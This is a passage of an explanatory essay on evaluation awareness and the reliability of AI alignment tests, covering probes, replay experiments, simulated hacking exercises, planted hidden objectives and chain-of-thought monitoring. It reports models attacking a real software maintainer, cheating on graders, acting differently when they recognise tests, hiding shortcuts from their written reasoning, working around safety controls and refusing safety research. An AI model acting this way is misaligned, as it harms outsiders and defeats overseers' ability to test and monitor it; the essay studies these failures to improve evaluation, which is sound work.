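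Precaution also works for only one threshold at a time. By assuming that its models have CB-1 capabilities, Anthropic avoided measuring exactly when they acquired them. It still has to decide whether each new model has reached CB-2, using a rule-out argument at a higher level of skill, where fewer people are qualified to judge the answers. If it assumed CB-2 as well, it would need safeguards good enough for a model that can replace rare weapons experts, and those might have much greater drawbacks than blocking some biology questions.

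## Alignment tests when the model can recognise them

Rule-out arguments concern a model's capabilities, but developers also have to judge how it tends to behave. An alignment test helps with that only if the model behaves in the test as it would in real use. Language models have become better at recognising tests, an ability called evaluation awareness, and some behave differently when they recognise one.

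### Why nobody can calculate the correction

A cold thermometer cools the tea it measures, but the drinker can calculate by how much. Suppose a probe at 20 °C has one twentieth of the tea's heat capacity and settles at 80 °C. Warming the probe by 60 degrees cooled the tea by 60/20, or 3 degrees, so the tea started at 83 °C. Besides the final reading, the calculation needs only the probe's starting temperature and the ratio of the two heat capacities, which the drinker can find without knowing how hot the tea was.

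For an alignment test, the error to correct is

bias = rate of bad behaviour in tests − rate of bad behaviour in use

Let a be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test. Let g be the rate of bad behaviour in those runs and h the rate in the others. Suppose also that the test otherwise resembles real work, and that the model never suspects a test in real use. The rate in tests is then ag + (1 − a)h and the rate in use is h, so

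bias = a(g − h)

To correct a test result, testers would have to know h, the model's behaviour when it doesn't think it is being tested, but that is what they ran the test to find out. These four invented models all pass 98% of the time.

| Model | Share of tests recognised | Bad behaviour when it recognises the test | Bad behaviour otherwise | Rate in tests | Rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
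| A | 0% | – | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| B | 50% | 1% | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| C | 90% | 0% | 20% | 2% | 20% |
| D | 50% | 4% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The test understates model C's rate of misbehaviour by a factor of ten. It overstates model D's, because D misbehaves only when it thinks it is in a simulation where nobody can get hurt. More runs would make the 98% figure more precise but would not show which of the four models the testers have.

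Testers could discard the runs in which the model recognised the test, but this would leave them with less evidence. If 300 independent runs show no bad behaviour, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 1%. If the model recognised the test in 90% of those runs, only 30 remain and the limit rises to 9.5%. The remaining runs may also come mostly from less important scenarios. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with high autonomy and discovering unethical information.

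### Measuring recognition and its effect

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to ask models whether a given text comes from a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins et al., 2025) asked this about 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. It scored the answers by AUC, the chance that a judge rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

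A model that can recognise a test when asked may never do so unprompted. Researchers therefore also look for signs of awareness in the model's written reasoning and in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. For activations, they usually train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell test prompts from real ones.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied probes to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Awareness, measured as the distance of the AUROC from 0.5, rose with model size along a power law. The paper says this law can be used to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models, which goes well beyond the evidence. The distance can't exceed 0.5, but a rising power law increases without limit, so the law must fail at some size above those tested. Probes also show only that the activations differ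 between tests and real use, and the model may not act on that difference.

The signal is also fairly weak in some models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an AUROC above 0.7 at the best-performing layer of each of the six open-weight models it examined. If the probe's scores for the two kinds of prompt follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.7 means the best cutoff sorts 64% of prompts correctly.

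Anthropic's system cards cover much stronger models. For Claude Mythos Preview, the notes *Evaluation Awareness* report how often turns in its behavioural tests showed signs that the model knew it was being tested. These signs appeared only in the model's activations in 6.5% of turns, only in its text in 0.8%, and in both in 0.3%. Another 9.4% of turns were unclear. Testers who read only the text would have missed about 86% of the clear cases.

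Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations could largely separate tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had been modest so far. The 43% that cheema cites for Mythos 5.2 and the 29% for Mythos Preview don't form a trend because they use different definitions. The first counts only transcripts in which awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice, while the second required only that the model consider that it might be in a test.

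None of these figures measures g − h, the difference that recognition makes to behaviour. Estimating it takes an experiment that changes what the model believes without changing the task. peralice (2026) ran a small one in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. The task offered an obvious chance to cheat, and in half of the experiment the prompt began with an extra line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

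| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.1 cheated more, but its result is better evidence of how it would behave elsewhere, because the announcement hardly affected it. Even the 34% for Fable 5.2 may understate how often it cheats when it doesn't suspect a test. If it already suspected a test in 30% of the runs without the announcement, and cheated in 7% of those, it must have cheated in about 46% of the rest.

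peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and the before-and-after comparison used one deliberately blatant trap. A second observation points the same way, though. On a whole benchmark of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, a third as often as Opus 5.5. On an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have exploitable flaws, it cheated anyway. peralice's impression was that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, and that only its response to recognisable traps has changed.

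### The replay of the Mythos 5 incident

Claude Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer of a real software project in July 2026, and in its reasoning during the attack it called the people it was targeting "personas". When AISI first disclosed the incident, it did not know how far the model "believed it was in a fictional test scenario" (quoted in Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

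Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation for AISI without an internet connection. On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, removed wording that described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer and the internet were real. Then they either let the model continue while another program simulated the responses to its actions, or asked it about the maintainer.

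After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet even after all 16 clarifications, it attacked in all 25 runs. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Mythos 5 would have passed a test that only asked for its judgement. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where they said that an attack would harm real people. For three of the six, this gap between judgement and action nearly vanished when the question was only whether the maintainer was real, so the size of the gap depends on the wording of the question.

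AISI also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out whether the incident was a one-off. Each exercise began after several failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, the main reason for holding back that appeared in its reasoning when it did not, and how often it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back | Stated that results were fabricated |
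|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers | under 10% |

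The two zeros at the bottom mean different things. GPT-5.5 stopped mostly because it expected the attack to fail, so a more skilled model with the same tendencies might go ahead. The attack rate rose from GPT-5.5 to its two successors, and Järviniemi and colleagues think growing skill may be part of the reason.

They also distinguish two beliefs that bias the result in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack because it expects no real harm, so the test overstates the danger. If the model instead thinks someone is testing its alignment, it may hold back, and the test understates the danger. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because the model may have thought its surroundings were simulated, although the attacks broke its instructions either way.

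The belief that a scenario is an alignment test makes the newer Claude models' results harder to interpret. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, though it identified an alignment test 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Later Claude models attacked far less, but they also suspected a test far more often.

### Better training or better recognition

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the two explanations for the fall. Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed. AISI can't rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised the test.

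Three findings favour training as the explanation for the drop in attacks. The newer models mostly gave scope or harm as their reason for stopping. Opus 5.5 also didn't attack in any of the 225 replay runs, where the model takes over in the middle of an attack. Finally, the drop is too large to be chance. Opus 5.5 didn't attack in any of 300 runs of the simulated exercises, three for each scenario, which puts the upper limit on its attack rate in this test at 1 to 3%, depending on how similar repeated runs are.

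After reading the replay transcripts by hand, Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that Opus 5.5 might have improved partly because it noticed that this could be an alignment test, which generally led models to hold back. A stated reason such as "out of scope" doesn't show whether a model suspected a test, because one that did might well give the same reason.

The result also depends heavily on the test. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of AISI's exercises. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in Anthropic's own simulations the model took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model. The tests count different things, so the hundredfold difference is not purely measurement error. Where the tests start may explain much of the gap. According to XenoSpectrum's account of the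 two investigations, models that recognised the harm early attacked less, but almost never stopped once they had begun.

Testers could get better evidence by varying how recognisable the test is. Suppose they remove clues until Opus 5.5 suspects a test in half of the runs, and then in a tenth. If training is responsible for the low attack rate, the rate should stay near zero. If recognition explains all of it, and Opus 5.5 would otherwise attack as often as Mythos 5 did (60% of the time), the rate should rise to 30% and then 54%. A result in between would show how much each contributes.

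Researchers can also inhibit a model's internal representations of being evaluated. When Anthropic did this to Mythos Preview, the model behaved somewhat worse in the tests, which suggests that recognising them had been improving its scores. This method comes closest to measuring how much the test itself changes the model's behaviour. But it can miss awareness that the model represents in some other way, and it may also affect other processing. Inhibiting unrelated representations of similar strength as a control would help to rule out the second problem.

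### Planted flaws as reference materials

Alignment researchers can train a model to have a known flaw, then give it to auditors who don't know what the flaw is. Such a model is called a model organism. It serves the same purpose as the samples with known cholesterol levels that a hospital laboratory uses to check its blood analyser. Because alignment research has very few cases where the true answer is known, this is a valuable way to find out whether a test can detect a flaw at all.

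In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model at Anthropic to exploit errors in the system that scores models during training, and to conceal this aim. Three of the four teams that investigated the model had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and didn't find it.

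Anthropic later gave the same model to an AI auditor. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that a single investigation found the objective 13% of the time, and that pooling many investigations raised this to 42%. If every serious flaw were equally hard to find, a clean audit would be weak evidence that a model had none. An initial 10% probability of a serious flaw would fall only to about 9% after one clean investigation, and to about 6% after a clean pooled one. Both detection rates come from a single planted flaw, so the rates for other flaws may be quite different.

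*AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties, which the models don't admit to when asked. An AI auditor's success in finding these behaviours varied greatly with how the researchers had planted them. Behaviours taught through invented documents were easier to find than those taught through examples of the behaviour itself, and extra training not to confess made behaviours harder to find. Some tools that performed well on their own did little to help the auditor.

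Chemists face a similar difficulty. Manufacturers process blood samples so that they keep, and an analyser can be right about the processed sample but wrong about fresh blood. JCGM's dictionary uses the term "commutability" for a reference material's ability to behave in a measuring procedure as ordinary samples do. Similarly, if the detection rate depends on how someone planted a flaw, it is unclear what rate to apply to a flaw that nobody planted.

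Mythos 5 offers one comparison with a flaw that arose naturally. In tests before release, Anthropic found its behaviour roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its activations showed awareness that these were transgressions. The audit had found the right kind of problem. But in AISI's exercises Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 8%, a much larger difference than "roughly comparable" suggests. Part of the difference is an artefact, because Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that it ran out of room in 153 of its 200 runs. One case can't establish a detection rate, but it shows that an overall score can hide a large difference in one dangerous behaviour.

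The incident has also given testers a known case to check their tests against, with a flaw that nobody deliberately put into the model. AISI's 100 exercises give a high reading for a model known to have attacked a real person, so the test responds to that flaw, at least in a model that rarely suspects it is being tested.

Either kind of reference is harder to apply to stronger models. *AuditBench* uses open models much weaker than today's leading ones, and an auditor's success on them is weak evidence of how it would do on a model that recognises the audit. Developers could instead plant flaws in each new model and train some of the flawed versions to behave well whenever they notice a test. An auditing method that still found the flaw would have passed a more relevant check, although the concealment would still reflect the trainers' own idea of what concealment looks like.

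### Written reasoning as a measurement

Most current models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators use this text as evidence of why a model did something. Järviniemi and colleagues say it was crucial to understanding the Mythos 5 incident. The text is useful only while it corresponds to what the model does, and that correspondence can fail in several ways.

A model's explanation may sound sincere but be badly argued. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave reasons that supported neither answer. In 90% of the replies the researchers examined, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12% it cited the date, 2026, which was correct. The researchers listed 15 types of invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion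 that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training that rewards finished tasks may have encouraged it, but they don't know enough about Anthropic's training to test this.

This kind of reasoning can mislead a monitor. In an earlier incident, Anthropic's automated monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look legitimate. The warning may also be missing. In the replay runs where they attacked, models mentioned possible harm to real people in 11% to 57% of cases, depending on the model.

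Training can directly break the connection between a model's written reasoning and its behaviour. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have seen a large improvement and missed the increase in unmentioned shortcuts. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

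Leaving a model's written reasoning alone during training doesn't fully preserve its value for monitoring. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps closely follows improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A monitor calibrated on a model that had to write out its steps may therefore miss more of what a stronger model does, even if nobody has trained the stronger model to hide anything.

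Anthropic's monitoring found no deliberate underperformance by Mythos 5.1. However, Anthropic ranks the model among the most capable it has tested at controlling its written reasoning and completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### Tests that are harder to recognise

The bias a(g − h) disappears if either factor is zero, so there are two ways to make alignment tests trustworthy again. Developers can bring g − h closer to zero by training models to behave the same whether or not they suspect a test, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. Anthropic asks this of Claude in its constitution, and Fable 5.1 behaved almost the same either way in peralice's experiment, though it cheated often. Testers can try to reduce a by making tests more like real work.

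AISI has simulated a coding assistant inside an AI company, testing three Claude models in a more realistic setting designed to reduce evaluation awareness. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, reports no confirmed sabotage of safety research by the four models tested. Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to work on safety research, which suggests that the test could detect unwelcome behaviour.

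The July cybersecurity exercise was convincing partly because it used the real internet, which is also why it affected outsiders. AISI has since stopped giving models internet access by default in such exercises. A simulated internet is safer, but GPT-6 Astra's 89% figure suggests that a capable model can find inconsistencies in it.

Tests built from deployment data are less artificial. Testers take records of real work and simulate how a new model would have handled the same situations. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.1 Sol uses such a simulation, based on internal traffic from the company's coding agent, Codex, to forecast misaligned behaviour. The tasks are real, but the simulation has to invent the consequences of any action the earlier model didn't take. The records also only cover what people asked of the earlier model, and people may trust a stronger one with bigger jobs.

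Real traffic provides a baseline for awareness too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that models showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of internal traffic, where there was no simulation. If models suspect a test in a share b of real cases, the bias becomes (a − b)(g − h). Testers can therefore accept some suspicion, as long as the model suspects a test about as rarely during testing as in real use.

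Researchers can also check a model's activations, which don't depend on what it writes. In Mythos Preview, activations indicated an awareness of being tested that the model didn't express. This method also needs calibrating, because researchers learn what an activation means from cases where they already know the answer, and a stronger model may represent the same thing differently. Agreement between the written reasoning, the activations and the behaviour is stronger evidence than any of them alone, provided the three don't fail for the same reason.

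Misbehaviour also remains useful evidence when a model suspects it is being tested, but good behaviour should then be trusted much less. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 said this while it was attacking a real person.

The remaining option is to measure behaviour in use, where the bias is zero by definition. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how, after three incidents in which Claude models reached real systems from misconfigured exercises, the company found a fourth and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to read more closely. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Most of these transcripts came from training and testing,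 but developers can search records of ordinary work in the same way. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls, or starting helper programs with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of completions.

Such a figure includes only what the monitor detects, and it arrives after people have started using the model. The Institute for Security and Technology therefore argues that control should rely less on tests before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. A developer would first give a new model limited work and compare its behaviour with its test results, then extend its permissions if the two agree. Each stage provides more evidence of whether test results match behaviour in use, but only for tasks as demanding as those the model has already been given.
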